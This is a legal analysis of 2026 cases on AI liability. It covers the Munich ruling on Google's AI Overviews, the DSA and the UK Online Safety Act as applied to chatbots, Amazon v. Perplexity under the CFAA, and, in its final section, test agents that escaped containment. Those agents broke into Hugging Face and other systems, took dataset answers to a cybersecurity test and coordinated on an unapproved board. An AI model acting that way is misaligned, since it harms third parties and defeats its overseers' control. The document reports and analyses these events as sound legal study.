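On two days in January 2026, the overview confirmed the suspicion, opening with "Ja" (yes). According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), it falsely claimed that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, cited phone calls that had never happened, often changed its name, and ignored written enquiries. It also advised readers what to do. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about someone else, which did not mention the publisher.

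The publisher complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the publisher then used. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it had no duty to act until someone showed it an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted that argument for ordinary search results in 2018, reasoning that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that an operator cannot check every page before linking to it. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can find what they need from the links alone, and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote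 them.

The judges refused Google the hosting exemption because they held that the overview was Google's own statement. The model had reworded the material and organised it under its own headings, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. Most importantly, the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold publishers responsible for a front page that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. This answer is convincing, as is the court's point that the publisher could not have sued the linked websites over these claims, because none of the sites had made them.

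The injunction bans most of the statements the publisher complained about, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had already changed the text, but *KI Flash* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm SKW Schwarz, explains that the court still saw a risk of repetition because the model could generate similar text again.

The ruling is narrower than it may appear. The court suggested that a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but did not have to decide this because the publisher had complained. Article 6(4) also lets courts order a host to stop an infringement even if the host is fully exempt. The exemption therefore matters more in a claim for damages, which the publisher did not bring. The decision was also an interim one by a court of first instance. Google said it planned to appeal, and The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly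 liable* quotes the company's view that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors".

### Other rulings on AI statements

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory looks less unusual beside earlier German decisions. In 2024 a court in Kiel held a business information site directly responsible for a false report that a company was about to be struck off for having no assets, although software had produced the report without human involvement.

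The Hamburg Regional Court took a similar approach to Grok, xAI's chatbot, in September 2025. A user of X had brought Grok into a discussion of state-funded organisations, and Grok's account replied publicly that Campact, a German campaigning group, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, and the account's operator offered no evidence that it had. In its order (LG Hamburg, 2025), the court held that the operator had at least adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the account. The court also rejected the idea that people discount what an AI posts, because Grok described its answers as based on facts.

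The Hamburg order is a few paragraphs long and does not discuss the hosting exemption, so it is weak authority on the DSA. But treating the operator as a host would have been odd, because the account was its own. MLex's *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents* reports that a Dutch court has also ruled against X over Grok, though that case concerned sexualised images, not false statements.

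Four days after Google lost in Munich, it fared better in a Berlin court. A company that sells branded perfumes had objected to AI Overviews that recommended cheaper "scent twins" and linked to the shops selling them. SKW Schwarz reports that the court did not treat this as Google's own use of the trade marks, because the text reflected the ordinary search results, each statement linked to its source, and a reasonable user would have seen it as a form of search.

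The two rulings are compatible, partly because trade mark law has a different test, which is whether Google used the marks in its own commercial communication. Neither settles whether Google is liable for faithfully summarising someone else's false claim. If Martin Hale, the roofer whom a rival's blog falsely accused of arson, lived in Munich and an AI Overview accurately summarised the blog, the wording would be Google's but the accusation would be the blogger's. The Munich court relied on both the new wording and the new claims, and gave more weight to the claims. The outcome would therefore be as uncertain in Germany as in the United States.

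### Platform or search engine

The DSA also imposes duties that vary by type of service. The heaviest apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Act came into force in November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

An online platform is a host that stores information at its users' request and also disseminates it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit this definition, since the developer does not publish it. The definition better fits a site where users publish chatbot characters for others to talk to, at least for the characters. When a chatbot is built into a social network, the network is already a platform. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, the Commission indicated in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the DSA if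 they were built into a service it had already designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's handling of the risks from Grok.

ChatGPT better fits the definition of a search engine, which covers an intermediary service on which users can search "in principle, all websites" (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The service must return "results in any format", and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues from this phrase that a composed answer counts as much as a list of links. Because the drafters left the format open, the definition could cover a product that did not yet exist.

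The word "intermediary" is more of a problem, because the DSA recognises only conduits, caches and hosts as intermediaries. Verfassungsblog suggests that ChatGPT is a host because it stores users' feedback to improve later answers. This argument is weak, since storing feedback makes OpenAI a host of the feedback, not of the answer.

The question soon became urgent as more people used ChatGPT search. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported about 41.3 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold. Six months later the average was 120.4 million. Euronews (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that this figure counted use of the search feature and "not ChatGPT use as a whole". OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure, about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

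The European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine on 31 August 2026. In *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, Hajdari (2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce risks to children, mental health and elections, undergo independent audits, and give researchers access to data. If it breaks the rules, it faces fines of up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

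It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) suggests that, in a local election, the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for. That would be a strange limit, since the second conversation is more likely to influence a vote. OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may be one of them. Their argument is plausible because a user can move from searching to chatting within one conversation, but the Commission has yet to say whether it agrees.

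Stan also argues that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield by implying that other people supply its output, but this overstates the label's importance. The DSA defines search engines as intermediaries too, so OpenAI could try the same argument under either label. Whatever the service's category, Article 6 protects a company only for particular information that a user provided. Google Search had been a designated search engine for three years when Google lost in Munich.

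### Chatbots under the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK kept the hosting exemption from the 2000 directive after it left the EU. The Online Safety Act 2023 separately requires online services to protect their users from illegal and harmful content. It applies mainly to search services and to user-to-user services, where one user can encounter what another has posted or generated.

Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explained in November 2024 how these categories apply to chatbots. The Act covers a site where users can share a chatbot's output with each other or create chatbots for others to use. It also covers an AI tool that searches several websites or databases, whereas the DSA's definition requires searching "in principle, all websites". Tools that can generate pornography have to keep children out.

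That leaves out a chatbot that talks privately to one person, does not search the web and does not produce pornography. The gap became obvious in January 2026, when Ofcom began investigating X over sexualised images made with Grok. Users could make the same image with the same model on X or on the standalone Grok service. Ofcom could investigate X as a user-to-user service, but said the Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone service.

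In February 2026 the government announced that it would use the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, to apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. The Act's drafters had assumed that people would encounter harmful material through other users or through search, but a chatbot can produce it without either.

### Results on the four tests

The hosting exemption covers what users upload to a chatbot but almost certainly doesn't cover accusations the chatbot invents. The Digital Services Act's definition of a search engine covers ChatGPT when it searches the web, and perhaps only then. The Online Safety Act covers more kinds of search tool but originally left out many private conversations.

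A company could have predicted the Munich result fairly well, since the Court of Justice had identified drafting as a sign of an active role in 2010. OpenAI also had good warning of its designation, since Vermeulen and Lemoine note that both the company and the Commission had treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines since 2024. It is harder to predict how courts will treat faithful summaries, or whether a developer is liable for a false answer before anyone complains.

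The EU created the hosting exemption so that companies would not have to inspect everything their customers stored. Denying the exemption to a company that generates the text itself is consistent with that aim, though no developer can have staff check every answer before a user sees it. The DSA's rules on large services match their purpose less well. They are meant to reduce risks to the public, but they apply most clearly to ChatGPT's search feature, which a teenager in distress may never use.

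The EU has not amended the hosting exemption or the definition of a search engine because of chatbots, and the exemption still produced a sensible result in Munich. The UK government decided that it had to extend the Online Safety Act, a much newer law, less than three years after Parliament passed it.

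## Computer misuse law and agents directed by a user

Copyright law and liability shields deal with what a model copies or writes. An AI agent also does things on other companies' computers. When it shops with a customer's login, the customer has agreed to this but the shop may not have. Computer misuse laws make it a crime to get into a computer without permission, and their drafters had human intruders in mind. In August 2026 an American appeals court decided for the first time how the main US statute applies to an agent carrying out its user's request. (Agents that break in without instruction raise harder questions about intent.)

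### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The broadest offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, section 1030(a)(2), applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), the law was extended to any "protected computer" in 1996. The term includes computers used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost anything connected to the internet.

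A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for commercial gain. Victims can also sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a plaintiff must show under section 1030(a)(2):

- The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
- The defendant had no authorisation, or exceeded it.
- The defendant obtained information by doing so.
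- The information came from a protected computer.
- The resulting loss was at least $5,000 within one year.

The first four elements are the same in a prosecution, so any reading that helps a shop sue its rivals also widens the crime.

The Act does not define "access" or "authorization", so courts have had to interpret both. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the defendant ran a site that combined a person's social media accounts in one place. It offered prizes to users who recruited friends and, with their agreement, caused invitations to go out through Facebook. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission arguably sufficed at first, but not after Facebook had expressly refused. It compared the company to a man who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but brings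 a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank throws him out, the friend's permission does not entitle him to return. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act.

Five years later the Supreme Court narrowed the other half of the phrase. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was permitted to use only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A person does that by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, not by entering permitted ones for a bad reason. The Court feared that the government's reading would criminalise any employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy. It left open, in a footnote, whether only technical barriers can put an area off limits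 or whether contracts and policies can too.

### How Comet buys a stockpot

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Suppose Ruth has logged in to Amazon in Comet and asks the Assistant to buy a stockpot for under $60. Comet, running on her laptop, requests a page from Amazon, as any browser would. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step, such as clicking on a particular pot, and send back an instruction. Comet makes the click, Amazon's server responds with a new page, and the Assistant takes another screenshot. This continues until the order goes through.

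Perplexity's servers therefore choose the steps, but every request that reaches Amazon comes from Ruth's laptop and carries her login. The Ninth Circuit described the Assistant as unable to "operate wholly independently", since it needs direction from the user as well as instructions from the servers (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

### Amazon's objections and the injunction

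Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. After the release, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon blocked Comet's digital fingerprint, the combination of technical details that a site can use to recognise a browser. Perplexity then released an update that evaded the block.

In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet worsened the shopping experience, for instance by not letting customers add products to an existing delivery. It also objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon's other main complaint was Perplexity's choice not to identify the agent in its user-agent string, the line of text that browsers send with each request to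 show what software they are. Amazon wanted the agent identified partly so that it could block the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the CFAA and its Californian equivalent, and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case ends. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026. She considered the question close, but found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that she refused Perplexity's request for Amazon to post a $1 billion bond against Perplexity's losses, a figure taken from Perplexity's market valuation. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

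On Chesney's reasoning, the case closely resembled *Power Ventures*. In each case, users had given the defendant permission, the website had explicitly refused it, and the defendant had worked around a technical block.

### Who "accessed" Amazon

The three appeal judges seemed unsure at the hearing in June. Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung as suggesting that the user "is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an agent ever has intent.

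On 4 August 2026 the judges ruled unanimously for Perplexity and cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. Judge Milan Smith's opinion avoided both the dispute over authorisation and Hinderaker's question about intent. Amazon's authorisation did not matter if Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

The court took the meaning of access from *Van Buren*, which described it as "the act of entering a computer system itself" or a part of one. It found that Perplexity's own servers had not entered Amazon's, because only the browser on the user's machine exchanges data with Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had explained this in a brief supporting Perplexity, and says the judges credited its account as the clearest description of the system.

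That left the possibility that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers by using the Assistant. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read this word as meaning a person or company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court cited a definition from federal firearms law, but the general definitions for federal statutes are almost the same, so this part of the reasoning is secure.

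The judges held that a user like Ruth is the one who uses the Assistant to enter Amazon, and that the screenshots Perplexity received and the instructions it sent did not "by themselves" amount to entry. This is more debatable than calling the Assistant a tool, because Ruth typed one sentence and Perplexity's servers chose every click. But she also opened the browser, logged in and decided to buy a pot, and someone who walks into a shop following a friend's directions over the phone is still the one who enters it.

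### The distinction from Power Ventures

The court did not overrule its 2016 decision in *Power Ventures*. It observed that the case had mostly concerned authorisation, with little analysis of access. According to Cooley, the judges distinguished the case because Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

The panel found no close match on the other side either. *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) concerned a browser extension that collected only data Meta had already sent to the user. The trial judge found that it did not proactively access Meta's servers. The Assistant does more, since its clicks make Amazon's servers carry out actions. The panel accepted that older cases offered no perfect analogy for an AI agent.

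### Lenity and the California statute

The court also relied on lenity, the rule that ambiguity in a criminal statute favours the defendant. Although Amazon's case was civil, the judges applied the rule because the same words define the crime. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes their concern that Amazon's theory could expose users to prosecution for facilitating Perplexity's access. The judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with a browser assistant, and thought this reading was far from the Act's purpose of preventing hacking.

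The court's use of lenity is somewhat strained, because lenity applies only to a "truly ambiguous" statute and the court had just relied on plain language. Lenity makes more sense when applied to the question of whose tool the Assistant is, which the statute's text leaves open.

Amazon had a better textual argument under the California Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. That law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone or something else to access it. Its definition of access includes "causing input to" a computer's logical or memory functions. When Perplexity's servers send a browser a command to click, they arguably cause input to Amazon's computer. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the state definition is broader but held that the question is still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the user. That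 explanation is weak, since two parties can both cause the same event. California's own courts have final authority over the statute's meaning and could disagree.

### The same purchase from a data centre

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they confined the ruling to access under the two statutes, on the evidence then before them. They also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win. Cooley notes that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a website's servers.

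Suppose that Ruth uses a service that runs its browser in the developer's data centre. She gives it her Amazon password, types the same request on her phone and puts the phone away. The developer's computer logs in, receives the pages, picks the pot and places the order. Amazon has already told the developer in writing to stay out.

The developer's own machine now exchanges data with Amazon's, so the developer lacks the fact that protected Perplexity. Calling the agent a tool no longer helps much either, because "whoever" includes companies, and the developer is a company operating the computer that enters. The letter makes it hard to call the access accidental. Ruth's permission is not enough to authorise it under *Power Ventures*, which applies directly. The machine obtains information as soon as it opens her order history. Loss would probably be the easiest element to prove, since Facebook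 met the $5,000 threshold in *Power Ventures* with the staff time it spent investigating and responding.

The developer could still argue that Ruth gave the order and its computer only carried it out. Commenting on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman cites a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company that stored television recordings for its customers. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But Goldman also notes that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, which by his account had supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and helped relay their requests. He expects courts to look for an undefined line beyond which the software provider becomes the legally relevant actor. An agent that runs in the developer's data centre and uses a stored password after an express refusal probably crosses that line.

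Ruth gets the same pot for the same price either way, and the same model may have chosen it. The distinction has some basis, because a company that stores her password can enter her account while her laptop is off, and a breach at the company could expose many customers at once. But the distinction depends on how a developer routes its traffic, which the developer can change. Wilson Sonsini already advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit.

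### Platform control and user choice

Amazon argues that an app that buys things from other businesses should identify itself and accept a refusal. It compares such apps to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The comparison is reasonable as a matter of business practice. A shop that cannot tell agents from people will also find it harder to spot stolen accounts, and if an agent misreads a page, the shop may have to deal with the return. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. Publishers have a similar interest because an agent with a subscriber's login could read articles that they sell to human readers.

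Perplexity compared the Assistant to an employee, accusing Amazon of not believing in a customer's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf" (Customer Experience Dive). It also denied collecting logins, saying that Comet kept credentials on the user's own machine (Insurance Journal, 2025). On appeal, it argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon has a rival shopping agent, Rufus, which gives it a commercial reason to keep others out, although its security concerns could also be real.

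The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. They also found limited evidence of a cybersecurity risk. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that barring the Assistant would reduce shoppers' choices and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

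The employee comparison supports less than Perplexity wanted, because a shop can usually turn away a personal shopper, even one carrying the customer's money. But the shop cannot normally treat the shopper as a burglar for coming in. The objection to Amazon's lawsuit is mostly that Amazon used an anti-hacking law to enforce a commercial preference. IAPP similarly argues that after *Van Buren* the Act does not cover violations based on contractual obligations.

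### What the ruling leaves with users

If Perplexity does not access Amazon, then the user, Ruth, does. The decision was partly meant to protect users from prosecution, but it makes them the only people the Act could punish for access.

Her risk under the Act is small for now. Amazon has given her an account and her password works, so the gate is up in *Van Buren*'s terms, and under *Power Ventures* breaking the terms of use does not by itself violate the Act. If Amazon closed her account or told her personally to stay away, and she sent the Assistant back in, she would resemble Power Ventures after Facebook's letter. Amazon could hardly show the $5,000 loss it would need to sue over one stockpot order, but a prosecutor would not have to prove that loss.

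Contract law is more likely to cause trouble. In a footnote, the court said that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon can therefore ban agents in its terms and suspend customers who use them. Goldman dislikes this because people might have to check every site's terms before letting software visit it. He concedes that Amazon made its wishes clear and that website operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but he expects them to claim more power than they need.

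### After the appeal

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, and the lawsuit continued in the trial court. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers contacted its own directly, it may be able to revive the original claims, because the August decision depended on there being no such contact.

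To win a breach of contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon must show that Perplexity itself agreed to the Conditions of Use, as Amazon's customers did. Otherwise, Amazon must argue that Perplexity wrongly induced customers to break them. Wilson Sonsini lists this second claim, interference with contract, among those the appeal left open, along with trespass to computers and violation of federal rules against circumventing technical protection.

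Amazon used its terms differently against Meta. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. If that storage and Muse's browser are both on Meta's servers, the August ruling protects Meta much less than it protects Perplexity.

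Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Amazon could not use robots.txt, the file in which a site lists unwelcome crawlers, because Muse did not identify itself by a name Amazon could list. He also treats the CFAA as no longer available. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic. Both overstate the Perplexity ruling, which covered only two statutes and one product.

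### Results on the four tests

The CFAA's text covers a user who directs an agent to access a computer, and probably a developer whose own servers access it. At least in the Ninth Circuit, it does not cover a developer that only sends instructions to a browser on the user's machine. Courts in other circuits can disagree.

The outcome was hard to predict. Two courts applied the same words to the same product within five months and reached opposite results. Perplexity took a serious risk by evading the block while *Power Ventures* was still good law. Developers now have a workable guide for agents that run on the user's computer, but not for intermediate designs, such as a browser that moves between a laptop and a data centre during one task.

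The statute did well when judged by its original purpose. Congress was concerned with hacking, and a customer who buys a pot from her own account is not a hacker, even if software does the clicking. The reasoning fits that purpose less well than the result does, because it would probably make the data-centre purchase unlawful even though the customer wanted that purchase just as much.

The judges were able to apply the 1986 wording, so the case did not force an amendment. Amazon can still block agents, close accounts and sue under other laws. If legislators revisit the Act, they could usefully specify whether an account holder's permission is enough when the website objects. The Ninth Circuit avoided that question for AI agents by ending its analysis at the word "accesses".

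## Computer misuse law and agents that break in without instruction

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, which nobody had asked them to do. A person who did the same would very likely face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the Act's main offence requires intentional access. A shopper who sends an agent to Amazon intends it to go there, while it is hard to find anyone who intended this break-in.

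### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well some of its unreleased models could hack. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards in its public products, in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

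The agents had also coordinated. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR counted more than 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

The date of the escape bears on what OpenAI's staff knew. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that OpenAI's first account put it at 9 July. A lawsuit that draws on OpenAI's later technical report alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and had taken control of an internal software tool a month later (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI allegedly took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July.

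Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Meta and Google made similar disclosures, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

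An OpenAI agent had also got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

### Whose intention counts

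Perplexity won its appeal because its servers never accessed Amazon's, but OpenAI could not easily make that argument because it was running the agents itself. The difficulty in applying the CFAA to OpenAI is showing that the company acted "intentionally."

The Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling eliminates the agent as a possible defendant, calling it a tool and not a person. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) concludes that a person must be doing the accessing, and that the challenge is to work out which one.

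A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant meant to access the computer and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to show the defendant had this knowledge at the time.

The engineer who started the tests intended the agents to run and to hack, because the tests measured hacking. But she expected them to attack practice targets, which she had permission to attack. No one has shown that she knew they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

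This problem seldom arises with older hacking software. Someone who writes a program to try ten thousand stolen passwords has chosen the method and the target, and so intends every login the program performs. OpenAI's engineers chose neither, because the models generated the steps, including those that led out of the test environment.

The 1984 version of the law covered people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally", a stricter requirement, so that people who accessed someone else's files by mistake would not become criminals.

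### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

On 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, invited a Senate subcommittee to take any of the long reports on the incident and replace the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm is right about the conduct. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was "out of scope and unethical", and another wrote that the plan was "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written such notes, they would be strong evidence of intent. The employer would probably be guilty too, because American companies are generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit.

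But the experiment adds a human mind to events that lacked one. The text a model generates before its answer is not the state of mind of anyone the Act can punish. Ohm seems to accept this. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his view that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases. His comparison is therefore better evidence of a gap in the law than of OpenAI's guilt.

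It also gives a different result for Anthropic, even though the three organisations were still broken into. Techdirt explains that Anthropic had told the models in some of its prompts that they were in a simulation. A human tester who broke into a real company after her employer told her she was attacking a practice network would have a good defence, because she would not have known the facts that made her access unauthorised.

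Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit of the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Current officials sound similar. Kash Patel, the FBI director, suggested at a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models with the intention of committing a crime. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, promised only that the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

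A June 2026 executive order directed the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order affects which cases prosecutors choose, but a president cannot change the elements of an offence.

### When a known risk becomes knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke in without instruction could say it had not known they were capable of it. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argued, the next one is at least "knowing". OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of agents over 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

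A developer may know that its agents sometimes escape without knowing that these particular agents will enter a particular computer, and this argument treats the two kinds of knowledge as the same. Criminal law often treats practical certainty as knowledge, so the rate of escapes matters. A developer that starts another test is taking a risk if one test in a thousand ends in a break-in, but it can hardly claim ignorance if nine in ten do. The rate can't be calculated from the figure of 80 without the number of tests.

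Courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court said this requires a person to believe a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Poor monitoring would count only if someone had kept it poor to avoid finding out. Even that may not be enough under the CFAA, which uses the word "intentionally", because intent usually requires more than knowledge. Kajunju's argument has a better chance under state laws that use "knowingly", such as California's.

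### Recklessness and corporate fault

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think section 1030(a)(5)(B) offers a way around the problem, because they say it contains "a built-in recklessness standard". A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. They argue that a company might be reckless if it removes a model's safeguards, gives it hacking tasks and leaves it some connection to the outside world.

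That may well describe OpenAI's conduct, but the subsection applies to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and then *recklessly* causes damage. Recklessness about damage does not make up for a lack of intent about access. A victim suing under section 1030(g) faces the same difficulty, because that section requires a violation of the Act.

In both precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite, the defendant intended the access but not the harm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled many of them. He had not meant to do damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a remote software update allegedly damaged a customer's car by accident, but Porsche had meant the update to reach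 the car. These precedents are a limited guide to OpenAI's case because OpenAI had built a barrier, though a bad one, to prevent the access.

Corporate liability does not clearly supply the missing intention either. Some American courts have combined what different employees knew. If one engineer knew that agents had got out in June, and another ordered the restart in July, a court might treat OpenAI as having known both facts. This would help show that the company was reckless, but it would not create an intention to enter Hugging Face that no employee had.

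Jack Nelson, a security officer and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but is still responsible if it does. The comparison suits a civil lawsuit, since courts have long made keepers of wild animals pay for injuries without proof of intent. It is less useful to a prosecutor, who has to prove the elements of the CFAA.

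### LASST's suit and the ban on blaming the AI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 under California's computer crime statute, Penal Code section 502. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused them to be accessed.

The words about causing access, which did not help Amazon against Perplexity, are more useful here. OpenAI's staff started the tests on OpenAI's machines with no outside user involved, so it is natural to conclude that OpenAI caused whatever access followed. LASST still has to show that OpenAI did so "knowingly". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The alleged restart on 7 July probably helps LASST most, but how much it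 helps depends on what the staff understood about the compromised tool by then.

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff cannot raise the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This AI-specific rule supports older laws, including some that do not mention AI.

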